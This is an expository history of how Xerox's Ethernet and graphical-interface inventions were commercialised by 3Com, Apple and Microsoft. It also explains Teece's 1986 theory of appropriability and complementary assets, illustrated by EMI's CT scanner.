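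Lawyers nearly stopped the talks. As Metcalfe remembers it, the problem was antitrust law, a sensitive subject at Xerox because of its consent decree four years earlier. He called Howard Charney, a lawyer friend who had helped another company sue IBM. Charney advised the three companies to keep marketing staff out of the room, invite government observers and hand the result to a public standards body. If this account is right, Xerox probably could not have formed the alliance without an open standard, a published specification that any firm may build to. Liddle, however, remembers the obstacle as patents.

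Xerox granted Metcalfe, a former employee, a non-exclusive licence to its four Ethernet patents for a one-time fee of $1,000. Other companies could have the same terms. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe the licence as a strategic choice rather than an oversight. According to Network Computing's *Metcalfe*, Liddle later told a panel that Xerox's one condition was that licensees could not change the technology. Their equipment had to work with everyone else's.

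Digital, Intel and Xerox published their specification, *The Ethernet A Local Area Network*, on 30 September 1980. It raised the speed to 10 million bits a second. Xerox had proposed 20 million, but Intel's process could not reach that speed. The specification warns at the front that its publication granted nobody a patent licence, and that companies had to apply to Xerox for one. The standard was open in the sense that anyone could read it and build to it cheaply, but Xerox still owned the technology.

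### IBM's Token Ring

The alliance took its specification to the engineering society IEEE, hoping for quick approval. IBM did not want to adopt a network from Xerox and Digital, two of its main rivals, and proposed its own, the Token Ring. In a token ring, the computers pass a short message called the token around a loop, and only the computer holding it may send. General Motors wanted a similar scheme for its factories. Its engineers disliked that an Ethernet packet might, in principle, collide for ever, whereas a token network limits how long a computer can have to wait.

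The committee meetings were bitter. At one point Metcalfe lost his vote because 3Com couldn't afford to send him to every meeting. IEEE eventually decided to standardise all three networks. Nineteen companies announced their agreement on Ethernet in December 1982, and the standard came out in 1985, according to the *Quick Reference Guide to the Ethernet System*.

General Motors' network failed early, but IBM's lasted about fifteen years and, by Metcalfe's account, made IBM a great deal of money. Ethernet still won, partly because companies had been selling Ethernet cards for personal computers for about three years before IBM's Token Ring came out. Ethernet also had many competing suppliers, who pushed prices down, and by 1995 it had a version that ran at 100 million bits a second, while most token rings ran at 16 million or less.

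Liddle contrasted Xerox's $1,000 with the huge fees for Token Ring. This is some evidence that the cheap licence helped, but the two networks differed in too many other ways for us to tell how much. Even the predictability that General Motors wanted from a token network was disputed. Metcalfe said a ring could stop for minutes when it lost its token. He was hardly neutral, but his interviewer, Len Shustek, agreed that there was a problem, though perhaps not one that lasted minutes, and Shustek's networking company had bet on Token Ring.

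### 3Com and the IBM PC

Metcalfe founded 3Com in June 1979, before it had a market. Its early income came from consulting for General Electric and from a contract with Exxon, which paid for its first three products and let 3Com keep the technology. Investors put in $1.1 million in February 1981. History of Computer Communications gives a valuation of $7.6 million, which would make their stake about 14%, though Metcalfe remembers selling a third of the company.

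A complete Ethernet connection for one machine cost $5,000 at first. 3Com's biggest early customer was Sun, a new workstation maker that bargained with Metcalfe over the price every Monday. Sun paid 3Com several hundred dollars for each card and put it into a machine that sold for $40,000. One of Sun's founders had earlier offered the workstation to 3Com, which turned it down. Sun also warned 3Com that it would eventually build Ethernet into its own main circuit boards.

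3Com therefore stopped developing cards for workstations and put its engineers to work on cards for the IBM PC, which had appeared in August 1981. IBM had turned 3Com away because IBM was working on Token Ring. But the PC had slots that accepted any company's cards, so 3Com didn't need IBM's permission.

3Com's EtherLink card went on sale in September 1982 for about $1,000. Intel was late with its Ethernet chip because its engineers kept adding features, so 3Com used a simpler one from a start-up called Seeq. Seeq's chip left enough room on the card for electronics that had previously needed a separate box. To connect the card, 3Com used a thinner cable than the specification allowed, which IEEE later added to the standard.

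Offices bought the EtherLink card to save money. A ten-megabyte hard disk was expensive, and the card let a group of PCs share one disk and one printer. When Novell released better file-sharing software, 3Com lost the software business but sold more cards, because Novell's customers needed them.

The way 3Com sold its cards mattered as much as the cards. Metcalfe had expected to build his own sales force, as most computer companies did. But Chesbrough and Rosenbloom suggest that he learned how many independent sellers 3Com could use from a directory of companies selling networking products, which he and his wife had compiled and sold for $125 a copy. Nestar, a competitor, insisted that networks were too complicated for shops to sell, but 3Com trained shops to sell them. Its most important reseller was Businessland, a new chain of computer stores for business customers.

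History of Computer Communications' *3Com* reports that the company made a profit of just $15,000 on sales of $4.7 million in the year to May 1983. In March 1984, 3Com sold shares to the public, raising $12.8 million at a valuation of $80 million. Its sales in the six months to November 1984 were $22.1 million.

3Com's sales peaked at about $5.8 billion in the year to May 1999. By then a large part came from modems and Palm handheld organisers, businesses it gained by buying U.S. Robotics in 1997. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom note that in June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at roughly 30% more than Xerox, but 3Com still owned most of Palm that month, so the comparison is a poor measure of Ethernet's value.

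PC makers built Ethernet into their main circuit boards, using chips from Intel, Broadcom and others, so customers no longer needed a card. The card business declined as a result, for the reason Sun had given years earlier. Meanwhile, offices replaced the shared cable with a separate wire from each computer to a switch, a box that forwards each packet only to its recipient, and connected their networks with routers. Cisco, founded in 1984, began with routers and started buying switch companies in 1993. 3Com made both, but in 2000 it stopped selling its largest models to big companies.

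Hewlett-Packard bought 3Com in 2010 for about $2.7 billion. 3Com's sales had shrunk to about $1.3 billion a year, while Cisco's had reached $40 billion. The open standard that 3Com had depended on also let Intel and Cisco sell to its customers.

Very little of Ethernet's original design is left. It now runs on separate wires to a central box, the arrangement Metcalfe set out to avoid in 1973, and collisions no longer happen on them. Metcalfe told the Computer History Museum that Ethernet is really a business model, in which private companies compete fiercely to sell versions of a public standard and customers refuse to buy anything incompatible.

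### Whether Xerox gave Ethernet away

Xerox licensed its Ethernet patents for $1,000 to a company that charged $5,000 to connect one machine. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think Xerox's managers judged Ethernet by what it would do for the existing business and saw little or no value in anything else that might come of it.

A royalty would have brought in little at first. A 5% royalty on 3Com's sales would have earned Xerox about $1.1 million in the six months to November 1984, a tiny sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. By the early 1990s, with many manufacturers selling cards by the million, the same rate could have produced substantial income. The main patent, which dated from 1977, did not expire until 1994.

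Ethernet might not have spread as fast with a royalty attached. Digital had been looking for a way around Xerox's patents before anyone suggested cooperating, and a high price would have given it good reason to resume. Intel wanted a chip it could sell in large numbers. Without those two companies, Ethernet might have connected only Xerox machines. Xerox could perhaps have charged a small royalty without driving them off, but a large one would probably have kept Ethernet from becoming the standard.

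Xerox was less generous with the parts of the system it hoped to profit from. It released the basic rules for moving data between networks, and Novell built its software on them, but in the summer of 1983 Xerox announced that it would not release the rules for filing, printing and electronic mail. Yogen Dalal, who had managed that work, told History of Computer Communications that Xerox was happy for others to make connecting hardware but did not want them to build machines that could compete with its own.

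This was a coherent plan to make the network cheap and common, then earn money on the machines connected to it. Nothing in the licence stopped Xerox from selling a $1,000 card for the IBM PC as well, but the company was used to selling complete systems to large customers through its own sales force. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom doubt that a business like 3Com's would have developed inside Xerox. Xerox's return on Ethernet therefore depended largely on how well its Star workstation sold.

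## The graphical interface, 1973–1995: from the Alto to the Star, the Macintosh and Windows

Xerox put the graphical interface on sale in April 1981, nearly two years before Apple and more than four years before Microsoft. By 1995 Microsoft was earning much more from it than either Xerox or Apple. Xerox lost its lead because the Star was expensive, slow and closed to other companies' software. The Macintosh cost less and ran other companies' software, but only Apple made it, while Microsoft sold Windows to nearly every other personal computer maker.

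### What PARC added

The mouse and the window both predate PARC. Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built the first mouse in the 1960s, and Xerox licensed it in 1971. Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, a drawing program of the early 1960s, had windows. IEEE Spectrum credits PARC's Diana Merry with the first overlapping windows, on the Alto in 1973.

Merry worked on Smalltalk, the programming language that Alan Kay wanted children to be able to use. A Smalltalk program consists of objects, which combine data with the operations that apply to it and send one another messages. A window, for example, can be an object that responds to messages such as "move" and "scroll". In most languages of the time, a program was a list of operations to carry out on separate, passive data. Kay spent two weeks, from four to eight each morning, on about ten lines that defined the language,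 and Dan Ingalls turned them into a working system. Smalltalk was small enough for two people to write a whole new program in an afternoon, and overlapping windows were written that way. Kay wanted them because the Alto's screen was too small to show several documents side by side.

A bitmap has only one layer, so it can hold only whatever is in front. To make windows seem to overlap, a program keeps a list of them from back to front and draws them in that order. Each window's dots replace the ones already there, so the last window drawn appears to lie on top. When the user picks a window at the back, the program moves it to the end of the list and redraws it.

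Copying all those dots was slow and awkward. The Alto stored them in 16-bit words, 38 words to a line, and a letter or window could start partway through a word. For example, a letter eight dots wide with 44 dots to its left begins at the thirteenth bit of the third word, since 44 = 2 × 16 + 12. Its first four dots fill the end of that word, and the other four go at the start of the next. To draw the letter, a program has to shift its bits into position, change those eight bits without disturbing the other 24 in the two words, and repeat this for every line of the letter.

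Ingalls wrote a general routine called BitBlt, short for "bit block transfer", that copies any rectangle of dots to any other place, even if its edges don't line up with the boundaries between words in the computer's memory. Drawing a letter, opening a menu, scrolling text and dragging a window could all be done by copying rectangles. Ingalls demonstrated BitBlt in early 1975, and within two months people all over PARC were using it.

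Bravo, a text editor by Charles Simonyi and Butler Lampson, used the bitmap to show a document much as it would print, with italics, several typefaces and letters of different widths. Writers no longer had to print a page to find out what it looked like.

Larry Tesler, another PARC researcher, worked on making editing easier to learn. PARC's programmers liked SRI's system, which had modes, meaning that what a key did depended on the command the user had already given. Pressing "J" normally scrolled the text, but after "I", for insert, it typed the letter J. Tesler and Tim Mott wrote an editor without modes, called Gypsy. The user pointed to some text and then gave a command, and could change their mind until they gave it.

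Tesler also doubted that the mouse was any good. He brought in people who had never used a computer, let them edit with cursor keys for an hour, and then showed them the mouse, expecting them to dislike it. After two minutes with the mouse, they never touched the cursor keys again. The test was informal, but the result is more convincing because it contradicted what Tesler expected.

### The Star

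PARC proposed a mass-produced Alto in 1976, and Xerox turned it down that August. Xerox was already planning the Star, which it gave to a new Systems Development Department rather than to PARC. *The Xerox "Star"* (Johnson, Roberts and colleagues, 1989), a history by several of the machine's designers, puts the design work alone at about thirty person-years. Most of the designers were in Palo Alto and most of the programmers in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, so many programmers had little experience of PARC's prototypes.

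The Star's main addition was the desktop. In 1973 Tesler and Jeff Rulifson had drawn a future computer screen with a desk, file drawers, folders and a wastebasket. Tesler describes the drawing in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Larry Tesler, part 2 of 3* (2016), but gives Kay most of the credit for the idea. Icons, small pictures that users can move and open, came mainly from a doctoral project by David Smith, who joined the Star team.

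A Star user saw a grey desktop with icons for documents, folders, mail baskets and printers. Opening a document brought up the software it needed, so there were no programs to start. Six commands, each with its own key, worked on almost everything: Move, Copy, Open, Delete, Show Properties and Same, which copied one object's properties to another. The user printed a document by copying it to a printer icon and mailed it by moving it to the out-basket.

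The Star could display overlapping windows, but its designers normally prevented users from overlapping document windows. In early tests, people had spent a lot of time rearranging windows so they didn't overlap, and the Star's 17-inch screen had room for them side by side.

### Why few offices bought one

Xerox (1981) announced the Star at $16,595, or $695 a month on a one-year lease, with the first deliveries in September. Customers also needed a network, a printer and other shared equipment. The Register (2013) puts a whole system at about $75,000. If that price included one workstation, an office with three would have paid about $108,000.

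The IBM PC came out a month before those first deliveries. The prices of the main machines fell quickly over the next few years:

| Computer | Year | Launch price |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox Star | 1981 | $16,595 |
| IBM PC, basic model | 1981 | $1,565 |
| IBM PC, equipped for business | 1981 | about $4,500 |
| Apple Lisa | 1983 | $9,995 |
| Apple Macintosh | 1984 | $2,495 |
| Xerox 6085, the Star's successor | 1985 | $6,340 |

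The IBM PC showed mostly text and was much harder to learn. But a company could buy three or four of them, equipped for business, for the price of one Star, and each was useful without a network.

Any company could also write software for the IBM PC. Xerox had chosen the Star's programs in advance and built them into the system, but had not included a spreadsheet, a program that recalculates a table of figures whenever the user changes one. Johnson and colleagues think spreadsheets may have done even more than word processing to bring personal computers into business. Xerox added one in 1983. *Xerox is trying to brighten its Star* (Business Week, 1983) attributed the Star's slow sales to its price and missing software.

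The Star was slow, too. Its designers had set no firm targets for speed, and they later wrote that they should have set some and cut any feature that made the machine miss them. They had also made each part of the software depend on the details of the others. This gave the Star its consistency, but it made the software hard to speed up, repair or extend, and Xerox had to rewrite much of it for the 6085.

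Xerox sold the Star through the sales force that leased copiers to large companies. This approach suited a networked system for a whole department, but demand was growing for single machines that a manager could buy from a shop. Xerox did not offer a stand-alone Star until February 1984. At the same time, it cut the price of the existing model by 34%, to $9,995, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Xerox Corp. Unveils 2 Star System Models; Cuts Price on Another* (1984).

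No audited sales figure for the Star seems to exist. The Register says Xerox made about 25,000 systems, and DigiBarn Computer Museum's *Xerox 8010* says "tens of thousands" shipped. Either count may include the same hardware sold as network servers or programmers' workstations. At the original price, 25,000 machines would have brought in about $415 million over the product's life, about a seventh of the estimate for the 9700 laser printer. Xerox sold many Stars for less than the original price.

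### Apple's visits in 1979

Xerox invited Apple to PARC and bought Apple shares as part of the deal, though in the popular story Steve Jobs stole the ideas he saw there.

Tesler recalls that a few people at Xerox's headquarters worried that cheap personal computers would overtake the company. One of them, Roy Lahr, came to PARC to find out who was paying attention to hobby computers. Most researchers told him these machines were "Mickey Mouse stuff" next to what PARC was building. About four, including Tesler, thought hobby computers were a serious threat. In Fortune's *Raw Footage: Larry Tesler on Steve Jobs' Visit to Xerox PARC* (2014), Tesler says Xerox then approached Apple because Apple had shown it could sell computers in large numbers.

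Xerox's venture capital arm, which the Raskin Center's *The Xerox PARC Visit* names as Xerox Development Corporation, paid $1 million for the right to 100,000 Apple shares. In return, Jobs wanted to see everything interesting at PARC. Tesler also remembers an agreement for Xerox's sales organisation in Latin America to sell and service Apple's computers, which it did for several years because Apple had no business there.

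Xerox's shares in Apple were worth $17.6 million when Apple went public in December 1980, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Jobs. Tesler believes that Xerox sold at about that time, which would have given it a profit of roughly $16.6 million.

Accounts of the visits conflict. At least two took place in late 1979, though for years Tesler remembered only one. Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit* places Jobs only at the second, whereas Living Computers places him at the first as well. Michael Hiltzik, who interviewed participants for his book on PARC, wrote in a column carried by ArcaMax that no other story from PARC's history had produced so much contradictory testimony.

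PARC revealed little in its first demonstration to Apple. Apple's staff saw Bravo, some drawing tools and a few Smalltalk programs, and Adele Goldberg of the Smalltalk group said that "what they saw everyone had seen". PARC had shown the Alto to about 2,000 visitors in 1975 alone. When Apple asked for more, Goldberg refused to demonstrate Smalltalk because she expected Apple to copy it. Xerox's management overruled her, as the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* recounts.

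Tesler didn't want to reveal everything either. He says the researchers hoped to meet "the letter of the agreement, but not the spirit" by showing mostly Smalltalk, which they thought was far too slow for Apple to use. The plan failed badly. Jobs complained that windows left tracks on the screen when Ingalls dragged them, or perhaps that the scrolling was jerky (Tesler isn't sure which). Ingalls changed the responsible line of code and carried on without restarting anything. Jobs asked why Xerox wasn't doing something with this technology. Bill Atkinson, Apple's main graphics programmer, had studied in advance and leaned in beside Tesler with a list of questions.

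### What Apple already had, and what it took

Apple had started both the Lisa and the Macintosh before the visits. Jef Raskin, who began the Macintosh project and had friends at PARC, was writing in the autumn of 1979 about a bitmapped screen, several typefaces and some kind of graphical pointing device. Atkinson had read about Smalltalk as a student and was already pressing the Lisa's engineers for a bitmapped screen. Raskin helped arrange the visits largely so that Jobs would see the value of work already under way at Apple.

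The Computer History Museum says that Apple's visit to PARC "reinforced" Apple's work. Tesler makes the stronger claim that the Lisa had no mouse before the demonstrations and got one afterwards. In an account on Mac History, he says Apple saw only about 1% of PARC's research but decided to redesign the Lisa around it. Both accounts can be true, because Apple had already chosen the screen and PARC showed it a working way to use one.

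Tesler gave one of the demonstrations and joined Apple soon afterwards, so he has some reason to rate their influence highly, just as Raskin's supporters have some reason to rate it low. But the mouse is a specific change that fits Tesler's account, and Xerox's later help fits it too. Lahr let the small company that made Xerox's mice sell them to Apple, and Apple also received a set of Xerox typefaces. When Tesler arrived at Apple and saw the typefaces, he asked whether they were legal, and his new colleagues told him they had come from Xerox.

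Tesler moved to Apple in July 1980. He had spent a year taking a prototype portable computer around the country to Xerox executives who promised to buy thousands but never did. The Register says 15 Xerox employees joined Apple after the visit. Tom Malloy, who had worked on BravoX, a later version of Bravo, was already there and wrote the Lisa's word processor.

These employees had agreed not to disclose Xerox's secrets. When Tesler asked some of them how they managed this in design meetings, they said they reacted to ideas but never initiated them. If an Apple engineer suggested something Xerox had tried, they could say it sounded promising, but not that they had seen it work. This rule kept documents and code out of the discussion, though their encouragement at the right moment must have conveyed a good deal.

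Apple wrote its interface from scratch and sometimes improved on the original by accident. Atkinson believed he had seen Smalltalk draw inside a window that another window partly covered. If a window is 300 dots wide and 200 high, and another hides a corner 100 wide and 80 high, the visible part is L-shaped. Drawing over the full rectangle would overwrite part of the window in front. A program can avoid this by dividing the L into two rectangles, 300 by 120 and 200 by 80, and drawing only inside them. Atkinson invented an efficient way to handle such shapes, and later learned that Smalltalk had never drawn inside partly covered windows.

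Atkinson and Tesler settled many other details by experiment. When the Lisa team couldn't agree on a feature, Atkinson stayed up all night programming both versions, and Tesler tried them on three users the next day. The number of mouse buttons was especially hard to settle. Xerox's tests had shown that people with one button made too many mistakes selecting text, so the Star had two. Apple chose one button, and users selected text by dragging the pointer across the text. Tesler traces part of the difference to a trick from Gypsy, which ignored the pointer if it wobbled slightly into the next line. The Star's designers knew about the trick but rejected it as imperfect.

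Xerox agreed to show Apple its research, profited from the shares and supplied some of the parts, so the simple story of theft is wrong. But the agreement did not clearly give Apple the right to build products from the research, and the researchers objected at the time. Xerox licensed Smalltalk to Apple and three other companies soon afterwards, but Apple found it too slow for the Lisa. Tesler has no doubt that Smalltalk influenced the Lisa and the Macintosh, but he sees little sign that the Star did.

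### The Lisa and the Macintosh

Apple launched the Lisa in January 1983 and repeated several of Xerox's mistakes. The Lisa cost $9,995 and was slow. Apple also intended the computer's built-in programs to cover everything a customer would need, so it never asked other companies to write more.

The Macintosh followed the Lisa a year later at a quarter of the price. It had much less memory, a smaller screen and only one disk drive, and it could run just one program at a time. But Apple gave outside programmers ready-made routines for windows, menus and dialog boxes, and wanted programmers to use them. The Macintosh sold far better than the Lisa, which Apple soon discontinued.

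The Lisa's failure at $9,995 is reasonable evidence that price held the Star back, since the Lisa had a similar interface and didn't need a network. The Macintosh was cheaper, but it was also open to other companies' software and came out three years after the Star, when chips cost less.

The Macintosh did benefit from one program written for the Lisa. Tesler's team had built a toolkit that made Lisa programs quicker to develop, and a Boston company called Compugraphic used it for a typesetting system. Apple cancelled the Lisa a week after Compugraphic announced the product, and Compugraphic refused when Jobs suggested it try again on the Macintosh. But other developers had seen the program, and Tesler believes it strongly influenced the page-layout programs that soon came out for the Macintosh, including PageMaker.

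### Microsoft and Windows

Simonyi left PARC in 1981 for Microsoft, where he led the development of Microsoft Word, which Johnson and colleagues call a direct descendant of BravoX. Microsoft supplied MS-DOS, the text-based operating system of the IBM PC. It also wrote programs for the Macintosh, so its engineers worked with Apple's interface before the public saw it.

Microsoft released Windows 1.0 in November 1985. It ran on top of MS-DOS and placed windows side by side, as the Star did. Version 2, released in 1987, let windows overlap, but few people bought Windows until version 3.0 appeared in 1990. By then ordinary PCs had enough memory and speed to run it tolerably well. Microsoft sold about 10 million copies in two years.

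Windows could compete with the Macintosh without being better, because offices already owned millions of PCs, along with programs and files that only worked on them. Windows let them keep all of this and add a graphical interface for about $100. Dozens of manufacturers competed to make PCs cheaper, and most paid Microsoft for an operating system with every machine they sold. For the Macintosh's first ten years, only Apple made it. Anyone who wanted Apple's interface had to buy Apple's computer, which kept the company's profit on each machine high but held back sales.

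### Two lawsuits

Patents protected the machinery of the laser printer and Ethernet. The interface was mostly software, and American courts doubted that software could be patented until a Supreme Court decision in 1981. Apple and Xerox therefore relied largely on copyright, which protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself.

In March 1988 Apple sued Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard, whose NewWave program ran on Windows. But in 1985, after a dispute over Windows 1.0, Apple had licensed Microsoft to use that version's visual displays in "present and future software programs". Apple listed 189 features that it said Microsoft had copied in Windows 2.03, and the trial court found that the licence covered 179 of them.

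The remaining ten mostly concerned overlapping windows and the appearance and movement of icons. The court held that copyright did not protect most of these, because they were ideas, served a practical purpose, or were not original to Apple. Apple argued that the judge should compare the overall look and feel of the two interfaces instead of judging each element separately. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in September 1994. It said the licensed and unprotected features left so little room for original expression that Microsoft would have infringed only if the two works were virtually identical. Apple did not claim that they were. In February 1995, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

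The appeals court also remarked that the idea of the desktop had come from Xerox. Xerox had brought its own suit against Apple in December 1989, ten years after the visits, asking for more than $150 million. It argued that Apple had registered the interface without acknowledging Xerox's work, and asked the court to declare Apple's copyrights invalid rather than simply accusing Apple of infringing the Star's copyright. It also accused Apple of unfair competition.

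Judge Vaughn Walker, who was also hearing Apple's case against Microsoft, dismissed most of Xerox's suit in March 1990. Apple had not threatened to sue Xerox, so there was no live dispute over Apple's copyrights. The unfair competition claims were really complaints about copying, which must be brought under federal copyright law rather than state law. Walker therefore did not decide whether Apple had copied the Star. A direct infringement claim would have faced the same difficulty that later defeated Apple, because the two products shared mainly ideas, which copyright does not protect.

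### Who had earned the most by 1995

Microsoft launched Windows 95 in August 1995, with an interface much closer to the Macintosh's than before. The companies' annual reports for that year show who was making money from personal computers:

| Company | Main product | 1995 revenue | 1995 net profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors | $16.2 billion | $3.57 billion | 22% |
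| Microsoft | Operating systems and office programs | $5.9 billion | $1.45 billion | 24% |
| Compaq | PCs | $14.8 billion | $0.79 billion | 5% |
| Apple | Macintosh computers | $11.1 billion | $0.42 billion | 4% |

(Microsoft's year ended in June and Apple's in September.)

Apple had nearly twice Microsoft's revenue and less than a third of its profit. The table overstates what Microsoft earned from the graphical interface, because the company was still selling MS-DOS and would have sold word processors and spreadsheets without Windows. Some of its profit also came from programs for the Macintosh. But even if only a third of Microsoft's profit came from graphical software, that was still more than Apple's entire profit.

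Not every company in the Windows market grew rich from cheap PCs. Compaq sold more PCs than anyone else in 1995, but its margin was almost as thin as Apple's because customers could easily choose another brand that ran the same programs. Intel made more than the other three combined, though it sold no graphical interface. Nearly every Windows PC needed a processor that could run software written for Intel's chips, and graphical programs gave people a reason to upgrade to a faster one.

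## Teece's theory of 1986: why owners of manufacturing and distribution often profit instead of the inventor

In 1986 David Teece, an economist at Berkeley, published an article in *Research Policy* that helps explain why Intel later profited so much from the PC. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce assets needed to make and sell it. By 1999 the article was the journal's most cited paper, according to Teece's own list of *Publications*.

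### How economists saw the problem before Teece

Economists before Teece mostly asked whether competitive markets would produce enough inventions, and paid less attention to which company would profit from them. Winter's *The Logic of Appropriability* (2006) traces the question from Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s to Kenneth Arrow in 1962 and then to Teece.

Schumpeter argued that an innovator needs some relief from competition. If rivals could copy a new product the day it came out, its price would drop to the cost of making it, leaving nothing to pay for development. Winter points out that this depends heavily on how fast rivals copy the product. A firm that earns $1 million a year for two years while it has the market to itself can cover $2 million of research, even if everyone copies it afterwards. Schumpeter also credited large companies with much of capitalism's progress, but he was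 unclear about why size helped.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated an invention as information, which is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge its value without hearing it, and once he has heard it he no longer needs to pay. Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox". Even a single sale creates a further problem, because the buyer can pass the information on for almost nothing. Without legal protection, the inventor's only safe course is to keep the information to himself and use it, but Arrow remarked that "he may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others". Patents help only partly, because using an invention reveals some of it and employees carry knowledge to their next job.

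Apple's engineers learned a good deal about Xerox's graphical interface just by watching PARC's demonstrations, and researchers who left PARC took more knowledge with them.

Arrow also worked out what an inventor could earn from a cheaper way to make an existing product, assuming a perfect patent. Suppose the new method saves $1 a unit. An industry of many competing firms that makes 1,000 units would pay almost $1,000 in royalties. A monopolist keeps its price up by making fewer units, say 500, so it would gain only a little over $500. Arrow assumed that the monopolist was also the inventor. An outside inventor would have had to bargain with the monopolist for part of that gain, which Winter identifies as a simple case of the problem Teece later took up.

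Winter had come close to the answer himself when he and Richard Nelson built computer models in which a firm profits from a better production method by using it across all its existing factories. Looking back, he finds it striking that they never saw the factories as one example of something more general. Hearing Teece speak at a conference in Venice in March 1986 changed how he saw the subject.

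### Copying, dominant designs and complementary assets

How hard an invention is to copy depends on the technology and the law, a combination that Teece called the appropriability regime. The regime is strong when copying is hard, as with the formula for Coca-Cola's syrup, and weak when copying is easy. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, is easy to copy because anyone who reads the steps can use it.

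Teece thought patents protected inventors much less than people supposed. They cover new chemicals and simple mechanical devices fairly well, but rivals can often design around a patent at modest cost, and infringement is hard to prove. Secrecy works only if a company can sell the product without revealing how it is made. Know-how that is difficult to write down is also harder to copy, because a rival has to learn it from someone who already has it.

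Petrochemical processes are unusually well protected. Most rely on a catalyst whose important properties come from its physical structure, so a customer can analyse the catalyst and still not know how to make it. If the customer breaks the terms of the licence, the supplier can stop deliveries, and the plant may have to close.

Teece also argues that an inventor can lose by being early. A new industry usually starts with many competing designs, as when early cars ran on steam as well as petrol. Eventually customers settle on a dominant design, such as the Model T Ford or the Douglas DC-3 airliner, and after that firms compete mainly on price and scale. Before then, a follower can study the first product, fix what customers dislike, and have its own version become the dominant design. De Havilland's Comet jet reached the airlines before Boeing's 707, but its design had technical and commercial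 flaws. By the time these were clear, De Havilland had sunk too much money into it and lost too much of its reputation to switch to a design like Boeing's.

Teece therefore advised innovators to stay close to their customers and keep the design flexible for as long as they could. This is much easier when prototypes are cheap. A large airliner cost more than $1 billion to develop even in the 1980s, so its maker could try only small variations. He also cautioned that the pattern fits mass markets better than small ones, where several designs can coexist.

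While the design is unsettled, sales are low and nobody gains much from a specialised factory. Once it settles, volumes rise, prices fall, and a company needs complementary assets to keep up. Teece sorted these assets by who depends on whom:

| Kind of asset | Meaning | Teece's example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Needs no tailoring to the innovation | Equipment for making running shoes, apart from the moulds for the soles |
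| Specialized | One side depends on the other | Trucks for container shipping: the shipping needs trucks, but a truck can cheaply go back to carrying other loads |
| Cospecialized | Each depends on the other | Repair shops for Mazda's rotary engine |

An inventor can hire a generic asset at the going rate, because its owner has plenty of other customers and risks little. But Mazda and the repair shops equipped for its rotary engines depend on each other. The shops' special tools are worthless if Mazda gives up on the engine, and Mazda will struggle to sell the cars if nobody can repair them. Before investing, each side will want some guarantee that the other won't walk away or demand better terms later.

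### Whether to hire the assets or own them

From these parts Teece built a sequence of questions for an innovator deciding whether to contract for an asset or to own it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Does the invention need complementary assets? If it doesn't, the innovator can start selling.
2. Are the assets specialized or cospecialized? If they are generic, a contract is enough.
3. Is the invention easy to copy? If it is hard to copy, the innovator can license it, or take its time to build or buy the assets, because no imitator is competing for them.
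4. Is the asset critical to success? If it isn't, a contract will do.
5. Can the innovator afford it? If money is short, a minority stake may be the best available.
6. Could imitators build or buy the asset faster or more cheaply? If they could, the innovator should contract and limit its losses. Otherwise it should own the asset.

Full ownership of manufacturing and distribution therefore makes sense for an inventor only when several conditions hold at once. Teece thought they often do, because strong protection against imitation is rare and most products need specialized assets of this kind.

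Contracts have risks too. Canon agreed to help develop Apple's LaserWriter and supply parts from its copiers only after Apple promised to pay for a certain number of engines and cases, even if the printer failed. Canon had to trust Apple to design and market the printer well. A partner can also learn enough from the work to become a competitor, and may be better placed than the innovator to serve the market.

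Some innovators lose even if they do everything right. This usually happens when an invention is easy to copy and someone else already holds the assets needed to make and sell it. Dow began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s, and many small firms with lower costs soon copied it. RCA did most of the work on colour television, but neither RCA nor its American licensees could match foreign manufacturers. Teece reasoned that, at the extreme, a company with a complete monopoly over a necessary asset could take the entire profit from an invention it had no legal right to.

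Even a strong patent does not fully protect an innovator's profits. A government can close its market to a foreign innovator, whose only option is then to license local firms. If the government also makes those firms negotiate as a group, they can hold the royalty down.

### EMI's CT scanner

Teece opened his argument with the CT scanner, which combines X-rays taken from many directions into a picture of a slice through the body. In a simplified example, a slice consists of four squares that absorb 1 and 4 units of radiation in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row. A beam loses 5 units through the top row, 9 through the bottom row, 6 down the left column, and 5 along the diagonal from the top left. Only one set of four numbers fits all these totals, so a computer can work out how much each square absorbs. A real scanner does the same for thousands of squares.

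Godfrey Hounsfield began applying this idea in 1967 at EMI, a British company that sold records and films and had a long history in electronics. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *40 years of CT*, no evidence supports the popular story that the Beatles' sales paid for his research. His first machine needed nine days to gather the data for a single slice and two hours of mainframe time to process it, according to EBSCO. Most of the radiologists EMI approached during development said there was no market for such a machine.

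They were badly wrong. Doctors first tried the scanner on patients in 1971, EMI launched it in 1972, and it went on sale in the United States in 1973. By 1977 hospitals around the world had 1,130 CT machines, according to the Science Museum Group's *EMI CT Brain Scanner*.

The machine was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed a great deal of training and servicing. EMI could not provide this and was slow to realise how much it mattered. It also underestimated demand. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2008), in *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, explain that only a few regional hospitals in Britain had such expensive machines, and EMI's managers expected much the same elsewhere. American hospitals, however, competed to have the latest equipment. EMI built a factory in the United States, but it could not make enough scanners of good enough quality.

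General Electric already sold medical equipment to American hospitals and had a good reputation for service. It was one of the first companies to buy an EMI scanner, which it studied to design around the patents. EMI had combined familiar parts in a new way, so the principle was easy to grasp once somebody had seen the scanner. GE began taking orders in 1976, giving it an imitation lag (the time between an innovator's product and a rival's equivalent) of about four years.

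In 1977 the American government began requiring hospitals to get approval before buying expensive equipment, and the market shrank. Technicare, another experienced American supplier, had overtaken EMI by 1978, and GE soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in October 1979. The same year, the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover by Thorn, another British company. Thorn EMI stopped making scanners in 1980, according to Grace's Guide, and GE acquired what remained of the business. EMI continued to collect royalties, but most of the profit had gone to other companies.

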